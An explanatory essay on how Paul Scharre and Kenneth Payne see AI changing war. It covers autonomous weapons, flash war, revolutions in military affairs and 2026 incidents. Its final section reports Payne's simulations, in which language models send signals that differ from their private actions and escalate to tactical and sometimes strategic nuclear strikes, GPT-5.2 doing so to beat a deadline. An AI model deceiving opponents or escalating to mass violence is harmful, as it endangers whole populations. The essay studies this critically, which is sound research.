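# Paul Scharre and Kenneth Payne on how AI changes the character of war

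## The four books and the terms of the debate

Militaries have used computers for decades to navigate, aim and keep watch, while people have made most decisions about whom to attack and nearly all decisions about when to start or stop a war. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to take over some of these decisions. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, and Kenneth Payne, a British scholar of strategy, have each written two widely read books about the consequences. Both ask whether letting machines take over decisions in war would change only the way of fighting or something deeper too.

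### The authors and their books

Scharre served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and then worked at the Department of Defense. According to a profile in TIME, he led the working group that drafted the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Since leaving in 2013, he has worked at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on military affairs.

Scharre's first book, *Army of None* (2018), is about autonomous weapons, which search for, choose and attack targets without a further human decision. Scharre expects militaries to field more of them, partly because combat is becoming too fast for people to react and partly because each country fears that its rivals will field them first. He wants people to stay involved in the decision as a "fail-safe", because such weapons would have "no ability to step back from the brink of war" (quoted in Klare's 2018 review of the book).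 He does not think the outcome is fixed. In *War Machines*, Carvin (2018) most liked that Scharre leaves people a good deal of room to choose which tasks the machines get.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre moves from weapons to national power. He argues that the outcome of the contest among the United States, China and Europe depends on data, computing power and talent, and on institutions that can adapt to the technology. He warns that the United States could lose its military lead to China by moving too slowly, but also warns against fielding unreliable systems out of that fear.

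Payne, a former BBC journalist, teaches international relations at King's College London and researches political psychology and strategic studies. In *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) he treats strategy, the use of force or threats against a thinking opponent, as a set of conscious and unconscious behaviours rooted in our primate ancestry. Because AI does not share that biology, Payne expects it to change strategy more than anything else in the last three thousand years of military history.

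*I, Warbot* (2021) focuses more on the machines now arriving. Payne thinks a ban on them would fail because they are too useful for states to give up, so he proposes rules for their use instead. He expects them to be "incredible combatants, but limited strategists". Hoffman quotes this phrase in *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot* (2023), a joint review of the two later books, and notes that Scharre and Payne would both rather pair people with machines than have machines replace people.

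### Nature and character

The terms usually used to discuss this question go back to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, a year after his death. Clausewitz described war as violence in the service of policy. He found some mixture of passion, chance and political reason in every war, even as wars themselves changed. He had fought against Napoleon and had seen how much war could change in one generation. Murray (1997), in *Thinking About Revolutions in Military Affairs*, quotes his account of the French Revolution, when "suddenly war again became the business of the people" and the old limits on a state's effort disappeared.

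Modern soldiers have turned this into a pair of fixed terms. Murray, in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West* (2021), takes his definitions from *Warfighting*, the basic doctrinal manual of the US Marine Corps. The character of war is its tactics, weaponry and framework, which can always change. Its nature, which never changes, is that it involves friction, chance and uncertainty. Friction is Clausewitz's word for the small mishaps that make simple things hard in war. Hoffman calls the permanence of war's nature an axiom of the US military.

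Whether AI changes the nature of war depends largely on what "nature" includes. Machines make little difference to Murray's list, since two fleets of robots would still meet fog, breakdowns and bad luck. But *The Revolution in Military Affairs*, a cautionary paper on the Pentagon's ideas about military change, has a fuller list that includes political objectives, human emotions, culture and military skill. If machines without human emotions make the decisions, an item on that list disappears or at least shrinks. Payne worries about this kind of change.

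Hoffman reads both authors as holding that autonomous systems are unlikely to change the nature of war. Scharre argues that people will still start wars, set their aims and devise strategy. Payne argues in *I, Warbot* that war will remain "something that is done by and to humans". By contrast, the publisher's summary of Payne's 2018 book describes AI as radically transforming "the nature of war" by changing the psychological basis of decisions about violence.

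Some of that may be a blurb writer's enthusiasm. The two books can also be reconciled. The sentence in *I, Warbot* opens with a condition, "even if machines make more decisions at the tactical level", whereas the 2018 book builds up to a chapter on strategy by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind. Payne can hold both views if machines change the nature of war only when they make strategic decisions, however many tactical ones they make.

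### Revolutions in military affairs

If AI changes only the character of war, the next question is how large that change is. Historians and defence planners use the concept of a revolution in military affairs (RMA) to address this. Murray and Knox (2001), in *Thinking about revolutions in warfare*, trace the concept to Soviet military theory and a 1955 lecture by the British historian Michael Roberts. Roberts argued that Sweden, under King Gustavus Adolphus, had done away with the traditional organisation and tactics of European armies in the early seventeenth century.

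From the mid-1970s, Soviet theorists discussed a coming revolution in warfare, and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov took up their ideas as chief of the General Staff. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* lists the technologies they had in mind as precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command. Together, these would form what the Soviets called a reconnaissance-strike complex, a network that finds targets at long range and quickly passes them to weapons that can hit them. The theorists already expected a second stage with lasers, particle beams and robotics.

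The theory reached Washington through Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon office that studied the long-term military balance. Marshall recounts this in his foreword to Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*, the published version of a 1992 assessment. He recalls that the Americans were building the new weapons while the Soviets did the thinking about them. His office first concluded that, since the reconnaissance-strike complex evidently worried Moscow, the United States should invest in it to worry Moscow more. It was only around 1991 that he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich concluded that they probably were, and that the change had barely begun. The term "military-technical revolution" later gave way to "revolution in military affairs" because too many people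 took the first to mean little more than technology.

Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*, set out the definition for a wider public. A revolution occurs when new technologies enter a significant number of military systems and combine with new operational concepts, that is, ideas about how to fight, and with changes in organisation, in a way that "fundamentally alters the character and conduct of conflict". That gives four elements: technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organisational adaptation. Each is necessary and none is sufficient. Together they produce a dramatic rise in military effectiveness, often tenfold or more. Krepinevich counted as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century. (He calls them "military revolutions", which invites confusion, since other writers use that name for something larger.)

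The change can be slow. Navies took about half a century to go from wood and sail to steel battleships with turbines. But according to Krepinevich, people recognize fairly suddenly that the old measures of strength no longer work.

Krepinevich's wording also shows how loosely people in this field have used "nature" and "character". In the 1992 assessment, he wrote that railways, telegraphs and rifled guns transformed "the nature of warfare", by which he meant the way forces organise, equip and fight. He used almost the same sentence in the 1994 essay, but with "the character of warfare". When a writer says that AI will change the nature of war, it is worth checking whether they mean its nature or its character.

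Krepinevich applied his test strictly. He thought the Gulf War of 1991 gave a glimpse of a revolution still in its early stages, whereas many observers took the quick American victory over Iraq as proof that the revolution had already happened. His reason was that US forces had shown no dramatic change of doctrine and no major new organisations. Even the precision bombing was less novel than it looked, because American aircraft had dropped about nine thousand laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in the Linebacker operations of 1972, roughly as many as in the whole Gulf War.

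Williamson Murray and his fellow historian MacGregor Knox thought one label was being used for two different things. In *The Dynamics of Military Revolution, 1300-2050*, they separate military revolutions, which vast social and political changes drive, from RMAs, which military institutions direct, though usually with great difficulty and ambiguous results. Murray's 1997 article compares military revolutions to earthquakes and RMAs to the shocks before and after them. A military revolution remakes the state and society along with the army, and nobody controls it. Revolutionary France, for example, put its citizens and their goods at the disposal of the state and tripled its army in less than a year. An RMA is smaller, but it can give a well-run army a real advantage over a badly run one.

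To illustrate the difference in scale, Murray suggests that a British or German battalion commander from the summer of 1918 would have understood the ideas behind the battlefields of 1940, 1944 and even 1991, whereas one from 1914 would have had no idea what was going on in 1918.

Historians agree more on the distinction between military revolutions and RMAs than on which events count as military revolutions. In 1997 Murray named four: the creation of the modern state, the French Revolution, the industrial revolution and the First World War. He listed nuclear weapons only as a possible RMA. By 2001, as John Morris relates in the Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*, Knox and Murray had added nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles as a fifth military revolution. In Murray's 2021 paper, the fifth is a combination of science, information technology and communications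 that began late in the Second World War and is still going on. Payne applies his own criterion and reaches another answer in his 2018 book, which has a chapter titled "Nuclear Weapons Are Not Psychologically Revolutionary". If historians who agree on the definitions still classify nuclear weapons differently, there is little reason to expect AI to fit neatly into either category.

### France, 1940

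Krepinevich thought the German defeat of France in May and June 1940 was the clearest example of what organisation contributes. In the full essay in The National Interest, he writes that British and French armoured forces were roughly equal to the German ones in size and quality, and that both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But the Germans had worked out a concept for using these together and built the organisation to carry it out, and they conquered France in six weeks.

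Conetta (2006), in *We Can See Clearly Now*, points out that the French tank fleet was larger than the force Germany deployed in the west, and that French artillery was larger and better. But the French designed their armoured divisions to support infantry, and fielded the first only in September 1939. The Germans concentrated their tanks for sudden, deep thrusts, with aircraft in close support and commanders who could redirect the attack by radio. Murray traces the German doctrine to a thorough and realistic study of the previous war. *Why RMAs Still Matter*, in The Strategy Bridge, quotes the historian Dennis Showalter, who took the fate of French armour as proof of "the uselessness of hardware without appropriate concepts for its use".

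The example is a little less clear-cut than Krepinevich made it. The two sides were not quite level in technology. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* reports the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser's finding that the French lacked a proper supply of radios, which fast-moving armour needs. The Germans were also lucky. They dropped a more cautious plan only after it fell into Belgian hands by accident, and the French had sent most of their best troops north into Belgium and Holland. Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995), the official German history of the campaign, argues that the German victory was not inevitable.

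These points weaken Krepinevich's stronger claim that intellectual breakthroughs and flexible organisation were the main reason for Germany's victory. They don't show that tanks alone made the revolution, since the side with more of them lost. Conetta thinks Germany's advantage came more from a willingness to gamble than from seeing the future clearly. He adds that most of the German general staff did not fully grasp what their own methods could do, even while the attack was under way.

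An army that adopts AI today faces the same uncertainty about concepts and organisation. Scharre's fourth battleground, institutions, closely resembles Krepinevich's fourth element. But the RMA framework deals mostly with the size and content of a change, while Scharre and Payne are more interested in how machines affect decisions. Scharre argues that competition over speed pushes rivals to hand decisions to machines that act faster than people can follow, at the risk of what he calls a flash war, a rapid escalation that nobody intended. Payne emphasises psychology, arguing that strategy grew out of evolved human minds and that a machine will reach strategic choices through a different kind of thinking.

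## Machine speed and human control: Scharre's argument

Scharre's argument has four steps. Machines beat people at some narrow combat tasks. A rival that fields them puts pressure on everyone else to match its speed, even if its decisions are worse. Fast systems on opposing sides then react to each other in ways nobody planned. Finally, people can no longer limit the fighting or call it off. The first step has good evidence and the last has almost none, which is normal for a forecast, but it means the conclusion depends heavily on the middle steps.

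### Machines in narrow contests

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, ended its AlphaDogfight trials with a simulated duel. An AI pilot from Heron Systems, a small contractor, beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" in every round. The score seems to have been 5-0, the figure in both Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) and the press release from Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event for DARPA. Scharre (2023) gives the score as 15-0 in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, an essay adapted from *Four Battlegrounds*.

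Scharre is more interested in how the AI won. It fired head-on as the two aircraft raced towards each other, a shot pilots are not allowed to take in training because they could collide. The AI learned this tactic without being programmed to use it, and one fighter pilot called such split-second shots "almost impossible" for humans.

He finds similar behaviour in games. Libratus, a poker program, sometimes bet twenty times the size of the pot. OpenAI Five, a team of AI agents for the computer game Dota 2, countered attacks faster than human players could, even though its developers had built in a 200-millisecond delay to match human reactions. So quick reflexes were only part of the advantage, as the agents also synchronised their attacks and could take in the whole map at once.

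The game-playing systems were also brittle. When OpenAI let an audience pick a poor line-up of characters for the AI team, the agents stuck to familiar tactics that no longer suited them. Human players found situations that Libratus handled badly, and its developers fixed these overnight. An enemy who found such a weakness in wartime would keep exploiting it while developers worked on a fix.

A simulated dogfight is also an easy setting for a machine. The AI always knew exactly where its opponent was, which no real pilot does, and DARPA officials said during the broadcast that pilots were a long way from handing control to AI in combat. In 2024 DARPA announced that AI software had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in real dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California the year before. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit but did not have to take over during the fights. DARPA did not say which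 aircraft won, so the evidence that AI can fly a real dogfight is much stronger than the evidence that it would win one.

### Matching a rival's speed

The second step does not require the machines to be better than people. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who pushed the US military to adopt AI, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals turned to "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre repeated the question in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit with a podcast. He fears an arms race in speed, in which militaries let machines make decisions they would rather leave to people, because being slower than their rivals would be too dangerous. He compares this to high-frequency trading, where algorithms buy and sell within milliseconds.

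Scharre thinks the pressure is only one factor. He notes that American officers are sceptical of removing people from the decision, and that in past military revolutions finding the best use of a technology mattered more than getting it first. Work's question also leaves open how much a fast but bad decision is worth. That depends partly on how much of the total time is spent deciding.

In an example with invented numbers, an army takes 120 minutes to approve a strike on a target it has found, and the missile takes another 20 minutes to arrive, for a total of 140 minutes. Better software could cut the approval to 2 minutes by checking the target and presenting the evidence to an officer who is ready to decide, which brings the total to 22 minutes. Removing the officer would bring it to 20. The first change saves 118 minutes and the second saves 2, so the army gets nearly all of the time savings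 while a person still approves the strike.

Scharre's forecast for the next few years closely resembles the first change. He says the US Army wants to turn satellite images into useful targeting data for its artillery in minutes instead of the hours it now takes, and he expects people to stay involved.

The example is an easy case for the human, though. If the target is a mobile launcher about to drive off, two minutes might decide whether the missile hits anything. The number of targets matters even more. One officer who spends two minutes on each of a thousand targets needs over 33 hours. The army could find a hundred officers, or let the one officer approve targets without really looking at them. Scharre expects attacks with thousands of drones and missiles at once, so the volume of decisions may make commanders lose control before the speed of any single decision does.

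Two minutes is already far too long in missile defence. Since at least the 1980s, militaries have had air and missile defences with an automatic mode. On a US Navy warship, the crew switches it on, and the system detects and shoots down incoming missiles without needing approval for each one. In cyberspace, Scharre says, Russian attacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. He expects attackers and defenders there to cede control to machines much sooner than armies do.

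The case for removing people is strong in these two areas but weaker for long-range strikes and ground war, where AI does not make missiles or tanks move much faster. Scharre thinks an exchange of missile salvos would still take hours and a ground invasion at least days.

### Flash war

The third step in Scharre's argument is an analogy with the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them in the next twenty, as trading algorithms reacted to falling prices and to one another. Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war".

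Militaries face a harder version of the traders' problem. Each side can test its system only against its guesses about the enemy's, because neither will share its software with the other. The first real test of how the two systems interact may come in a crisis, with ships and aircraft close together. Scharre worries that a machine will do something surprising and that the other government will not know whether anyone intended it. If that government has automated its response, its system may react before anyone can find out.

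Financial exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too violently. In 2010, a five-second pause in one important futures market was enough to steady prices. But an exchange owns the market and can stop all trading at once. Nobody has that power over two countries at war, and Scharre sees no good way to pause the fighting.

The analogy is imperfect. Most weapons travel far more slowly than an order to sell shares, so leaders would usually have at least a few minutes to make a phone call. But share prices can recover within half an hour, and a government that has lost a ship and its crew may not want to return to the way things were. A plausible flash war might begin with a very fast exchange, by cyberattack or between air defences and drones, and then escalate at the ordinary human pace. No flash war has happened yet, so it is hard to say how likely even this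 milder version is.

Scharre also points out that a government can tell human forces to defend themselves but not to start a war, and leave them to work out what this means in a given situation. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions as people do, and thinks that more autonomy would have made the Cuban Missile Crisis more likely to escalate.

Some Chinese scholars call the last step a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to control. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, use the word "hyperwar" for much the same idea. Scharre compares the people in such a war to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general plan but cannot step in while the ball is moving. He asks how anyone would end a war like this, and admits there are no good answers yet.

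Scharre does not believe that robot armies will settle wars without bloodshed, because politically "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end". If he is right, people will still decide when to stop, however fast the machines fight. The danger then is that terrible damage happens before anyone can decide, or that a government orders a halt and its weapons, cut off by jamming, never receive the order. Engineers could reduce the second danger, for instance by building weapons that shut down after a set time, but that would not reduce the first.

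### The Patriot shootdowns and Petrov's false alarm

Automatic air defences have already killed people on their own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Scharre mentions these accidents as part of militaries' limited experience with machine control. The Patriot system mistook the Tornado for a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The battery's crew made the decision to fire, but they had very little time to judge and believed the system, so human control did not prevent the accident.

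In Scharre's favourite example of human judgement, a Soviet officer correctly rejected a computer's warning. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on watch in a bunker outside Moscow when the early-warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov did not much trust the satellites behind the warning, which he knew were new, and he thought an American attack with only five missiles made no sense. He called the crews of the ground radars, who saw nothing, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The satellites had picked up sunlight glinting off clouds.

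Scharre argues that an automated system would have followed its programming. It could not have questioned whether the satellites were reliable, and it would not have known what was at stake.

This argument is convincing about the software of 1983. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, asked whether a modern language model might have enough context to reason as Petrov did. Scharre replied that it might, but that nobody could say how reliably. There are no good training data for a surprise nuclear attack and no way to measure how well a system predicts one. If a model estimated a 70% chance of attack, its explanation might not match the process that produced the number. Payne has nonetheless tried to learn something about language models' judgement by using them in simulated nuclear crises.

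Scharre also warns about bad data, citing VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s for predicting an American attack from signs such as blood bank stocks. The KGB rewarded its agents for sending reports, so they sent bogus ones. In such a crisis, Scharre would rather have an AI argue that the alarm is false than predict an attack, so that the officers on duty have a list of things to check.

Petrov is a slightly awkward example for the argument, since he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. But he had a few minutes, a second source of information and a reason to distrust the first. The Patriot crew had much less to go on. How much protection a human in the loop offers seems to depend heavily on whether that person has time, other information and grounds for doubt, and a military that speeds up its decisions may remove these while leaving the human in place.

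### Scharre's timeline and the events of 2026

In the same December 2025 interview, Scharre gave rough dates. Over the next five to ten years, he expected more drones with gradually increasing autonomy, and probably some isolated uses of autonomous weapons. In 15 to 20 years, there might be small swarms for tactical jobs and wider use of autonomous weapons. Something like a battlefield singularity might come in 30 or 40 years. He thought the main obstacle was how slowly militaries adopt new technology, more than the technology itself.

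The first stage took less than five years. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and then pick its own target there, most likely a propane tank.

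Most of the evidence comes from the wreckage. Ukrainian investigators examined debris from this attack and others in the city, and found small Nvidia computers but no antennas. The software was not encrypted, so they could see terrain images for navigation and the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs. The account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war, though the lack of antennas fits it well. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

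Autonomous weapons may have killed people earlier in this war. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report about a one-off test near Bakhmut roughly two years before. According to the Ukrainian manufacturer, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy whatever they came across, and killed two Russian soldiers. If this is true, Scharre's first stage had begun before he made the forecast.

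The Zaporizhzhia drone fits Scharre's timeline better than his argument about speed, because hitting a propane tank doesn't require a decision in milliseconds. Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, and that an autonomous drone does not need a pilot. It also has no radio link for the enemy to jam. These are good enough reasons to remove the person even if the machine decides no faster. The drone's autonomy was also fairly narrow. People had chosen the petrol station, leaving the drone to choose only what to hit there, and it did not reach its target.

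A second case from 2026 involved a chatbot rather than an autonomous weapon. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's account that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report.

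Aircraft were already in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to war, but US forces boarding a Chinese vessel over cargo that a chatbot had misidentified would have been a serious incident.

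People were in the loop at every stage here, but they trusted the report, partly because it looked like any other. Speed may have played some part, since the Pentagon had adopted a strategy in January to bring AI into its operations faster, but misplaced trust explains more. Scharre has a similar worry, that people who see a machine do one task well tend to assume it can do the next one, as some early Tesla drivers did with fatal results. He also foresaw commanders relying on intelligence that AI had analysed and written up, but put this in the 15-to-20-year stage. A cruder version, with one analyst using a chatbot, appeared within months.

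### Rules for human control

American policy does not require a human in the loop, although senior officers often talk as if it did. Scharre's working group drafted the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, and the department revised it in 2023. The directive calls for designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review some systems. The word "appropriate" is broad enough to allow a ship's automatic defences, which is sensible, and it could allow much more if commanders came to think that the enemy's speed required it.

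Scharre wants a firmer rule for nuclear weapons, where he thinks agreement should be easy. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use them, and France and Britain have made similar public statements. Scharre would like Russia to join and all five governments to spell out what the commitment means in practice. It could cover only the final order to launch, or also the warning systems that alert a president to incoming missiles. Petrov's case suggests that control over the warning systems matters about as much as control over the launch order.

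Limits on automation are hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, and submarines when they come into port, but they can't observe the software and internal procedures that such limits would govern. No nuclear power will let foreign inspectors into its command system, because what they learned could help an enemy disable it.

Scharre's partial answer is that some promises do not need checking. The United States gave up biological weapons and would not want them back even if others cheated, because the weapons could so easily harm their owner. The same reasoning applies to automated nuclear launch if it is a bad idea regardless of what a rival does. It does not apply well to conventional weapons, because a country that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too, which is Work's question again. Scharre says he finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but does not know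 how anyone would put it into practice.

None of these rules would have stopped the report about the Chinese ship, because the chatbot did not control a weapon. According to Schuler, CNN found that different parts of the US military and intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking the systems' output. The United States could adopt such a standard without negotiating with other countries.

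## Strategy as human psychology: Payne's argument and his tests of it

In *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, Payne treats strategy as a skill that people evolved because they lived in groups that fought each other. A group could win by assembling more fighters or by deceiving and surprising its enemies. Both methods depend on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. People needed it to keep allies together as well as to outwit enemies.

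Group life also affected strategy in other ways. People care about belonging and about their standing with others, and they rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that give a quick answer when information is poor. The reviewer for NDU Press (2019) highlights Payne's point that emotion shapes strategies and people justify them afterwards. A government that goes to war over an insult and then says vital interests were at stake would fit this account.

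An artificial general intelligence would have none of this history. Payne expects it to lack a survival instinct and any need to get along with a group. He also expects it to keep looking for the best solution by whatever measure it has, whereas people usually settle for one that is good enough. That could go badly in war, because governments often change their aims as the fighting goes on. The reviewer for Air University Press explains that a country that takes time to give its AI new goals would fall behind an enemy whose AI keeps going. Scharre's speed problem would then apply to the aims of the war too.

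Payne admits that some of his evidence from anthropology and psychology is speculative, and his three historical cases (ancient Greece, Napoleonic Europe and the nuclear age) are all Western. But the weakest step in his argument is probably the one from how a mind originated to how it behaves. A machine that did not evolve could still pick up human habits in another way, and large language models learn from vast amounts of human writing.

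Payne has since found evidence of this. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested language models against prospect theory, which holds, among other things, that people gamble more readily to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The models showed similar tendencies, though how strongly depended on the scenario. He concluded that they had acquired human heuristics along with human language. So a machine can share some human psychology without having evolved, and which parts it shares is an empirical question.

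### Good tacticians, limited strategists

*I, Warbot* came out before most of this was visible. Payne thought machines would fight well but make poor strategists, mainly because they lacked the right kind of creativity and were bad at understanding what others are thinking.

Salisbury (2021) sets out the first reason in *Warbots*, her review of the book. It draws on a typology of creativity from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within a given set of rules, combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas in new ways, and transformational creativity changes the rules. According to Salisbury, machines excel at exploratory creativity but only appear to manage the combinatorial kind, because they are just searching through more options than people can. She says they are incapable of transformational creativity, which she thinks strategy needs.

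Payne's example, from a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, was a move that astonished experts when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Some of them called it intuition, but Payne called it search. Go is a "toy universe" with fixed rules, and he thinks air combat is similar enough for machines to excel at it, as the AlphaDogfight result suggests. Governments, however, aren't given the rules of a war and must decide their own goals.

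The creativity argument looks weaker now that AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The solutions may not be transformational in Boden's sense, since even a very original proof can follow the ordinary rules of mathematics. But most good strategy doesn't change the rules either. The more important difference between mathematics and strategy is that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas nobody can check in advance whether an enemy will give in.

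That leaves mindreading, which Payne called AI's strategic weakness. His favourite human example is President Kennedy in the Cuban Missile Crisis, who told his aides to think about what was going on inside Khrushchev's head. When Kennedy asked Curtis LeMay, the air force chief, how Khrushchev would respond to an invasion of Cuba, LeMay replied that he would do nothing. (Evidently not every human strategist has the skill.)

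Payne expected AI to enter strategy as part of a human-machine team, because people and machines seemed to have different strengths. His model was centaur chess, in which a human player tries out moves on a computer before choosing one. In the book he imagines such a team making strategy and calls it the "Universal Schelling Machine", after Thomas Schelling, the American theorist of threats and bargaining. Salisbury notes that Payne ends up with more questions than answers. The people might defer to the machine too much or ignore it, and the enemy might not know whose judgement it was facing.

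A war game at RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that the last problem could be serious. No AI took part, but the human players were told that both sides had autonomous systems at the strategic level. As Payne remembers it, each side feared that the enemy's system was more likely to escalate than its own, so both escalated quickly to act first. The players' beliefs about the systems were enough to change their behaviour.

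Payne's rules for warbots also raise the mindreading problem. A warbot should kill only the people its commander wants killed, as humanely as possible. It should understand the commander's intentions and work creatively to achieve them, which requires much the same ability that Payne thought machines lacked. It should also protect the people on its own side, sacrificing itself if necessary, but not at the expense of the mission.

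### Which part of war's nature changes

In the interview, Payne clarifies that he divides the nature of war into two parts. He expects war to remain violence between groups of people, full of emotion and chance. But he thinks AI will change the other part, the way people make decisions, and he calls this "the really profound change".

*I, Warbot* narrows the 2018 claim without withdrawing it. Hoffman's reading, that Payne thinks autonomous systems are unlikely to change the nature of war, fits only the first part. Payne also describes a gradual change in decision-making, in which machines take over small tactical choices first, and these accumulate until a machine might be moving reserves around a whole theatre of war. He wants a "firebreak" somewhere above that level, where people take over, though he says its location isn't clear. In 2021 he thought machines were a "bit of a duffer" at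 strategy, "for now, at least", so he expected people to keep a role in it for the rest of his lifetime.

Someone who defines war's nature more narrowly could accept all of this and call it a change in war's character. It is more useful to ask whether machines make strategic decisions differently from people.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

To test this, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in 2025 in which language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where two players do well if both cooperate but each is always tempted to betray the other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished betrayal. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile players, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponents.

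Payne's next experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), was much closer to war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, characters who closely resembled Kennedy and Khrushchev. One state had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

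On every turn, a model first wrote a reflection on the crisis, its opponent and its own abilities. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population, based on the escalation ladder of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but Payne scored them from -95 to 1,000. The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game.

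Claude did best overall, winning eight of its 12 games against the other two models. Most strikingly, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It mostly showed restraint in the open-ended games, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. But when it was about to lose a game with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons. In a race for mineral deposits that ended on turn 15, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and won with a tactical nuclear strike.

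These deadlines do not test Scharre's argument about speed, because Payne counted them in turns and the models did not have to think any faster. The deadlines instead made a loss final. They also came with different stories. Payne told the models in one scenario that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered" to save the regime. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline from the story. But he mentions early rounds in which he did not enforce the deadline and GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario, so the deadline probably had some effect of its own. Running the same scenario many times with and without a deadline would show whether it did.

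### Signals, strikes and accidents

News coverage often failed to distinguish between talking about nuclear weapons, using them on the battlefield and destroying cities. Two of Payne's results were the same figure, 95%, which probably added to the confusion. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, though signalling can be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. At least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used the signalling result in its headline, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* used the result for tactical use.

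The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high. Payne counted every action with a score of 450 or more, including two threats against the enemy's homeland, at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires anything. He notes three occasions when a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. The correction is small, though, because the only game that clearly stayed below the threshold was GPT-5.2's match against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going past signalling.

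The bottom row is much more misleading, because only one of the three strategic nuclear wars was chosen, by Gemini. The other two, both by GPT-5.2, came from a rule that simulated accidents. Once a model reached nuclear signalling, each of its actions had a 5-15% chance of moving one to three steps up the escalation ladder, and only that model knew the escalation was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into attacks on cities.

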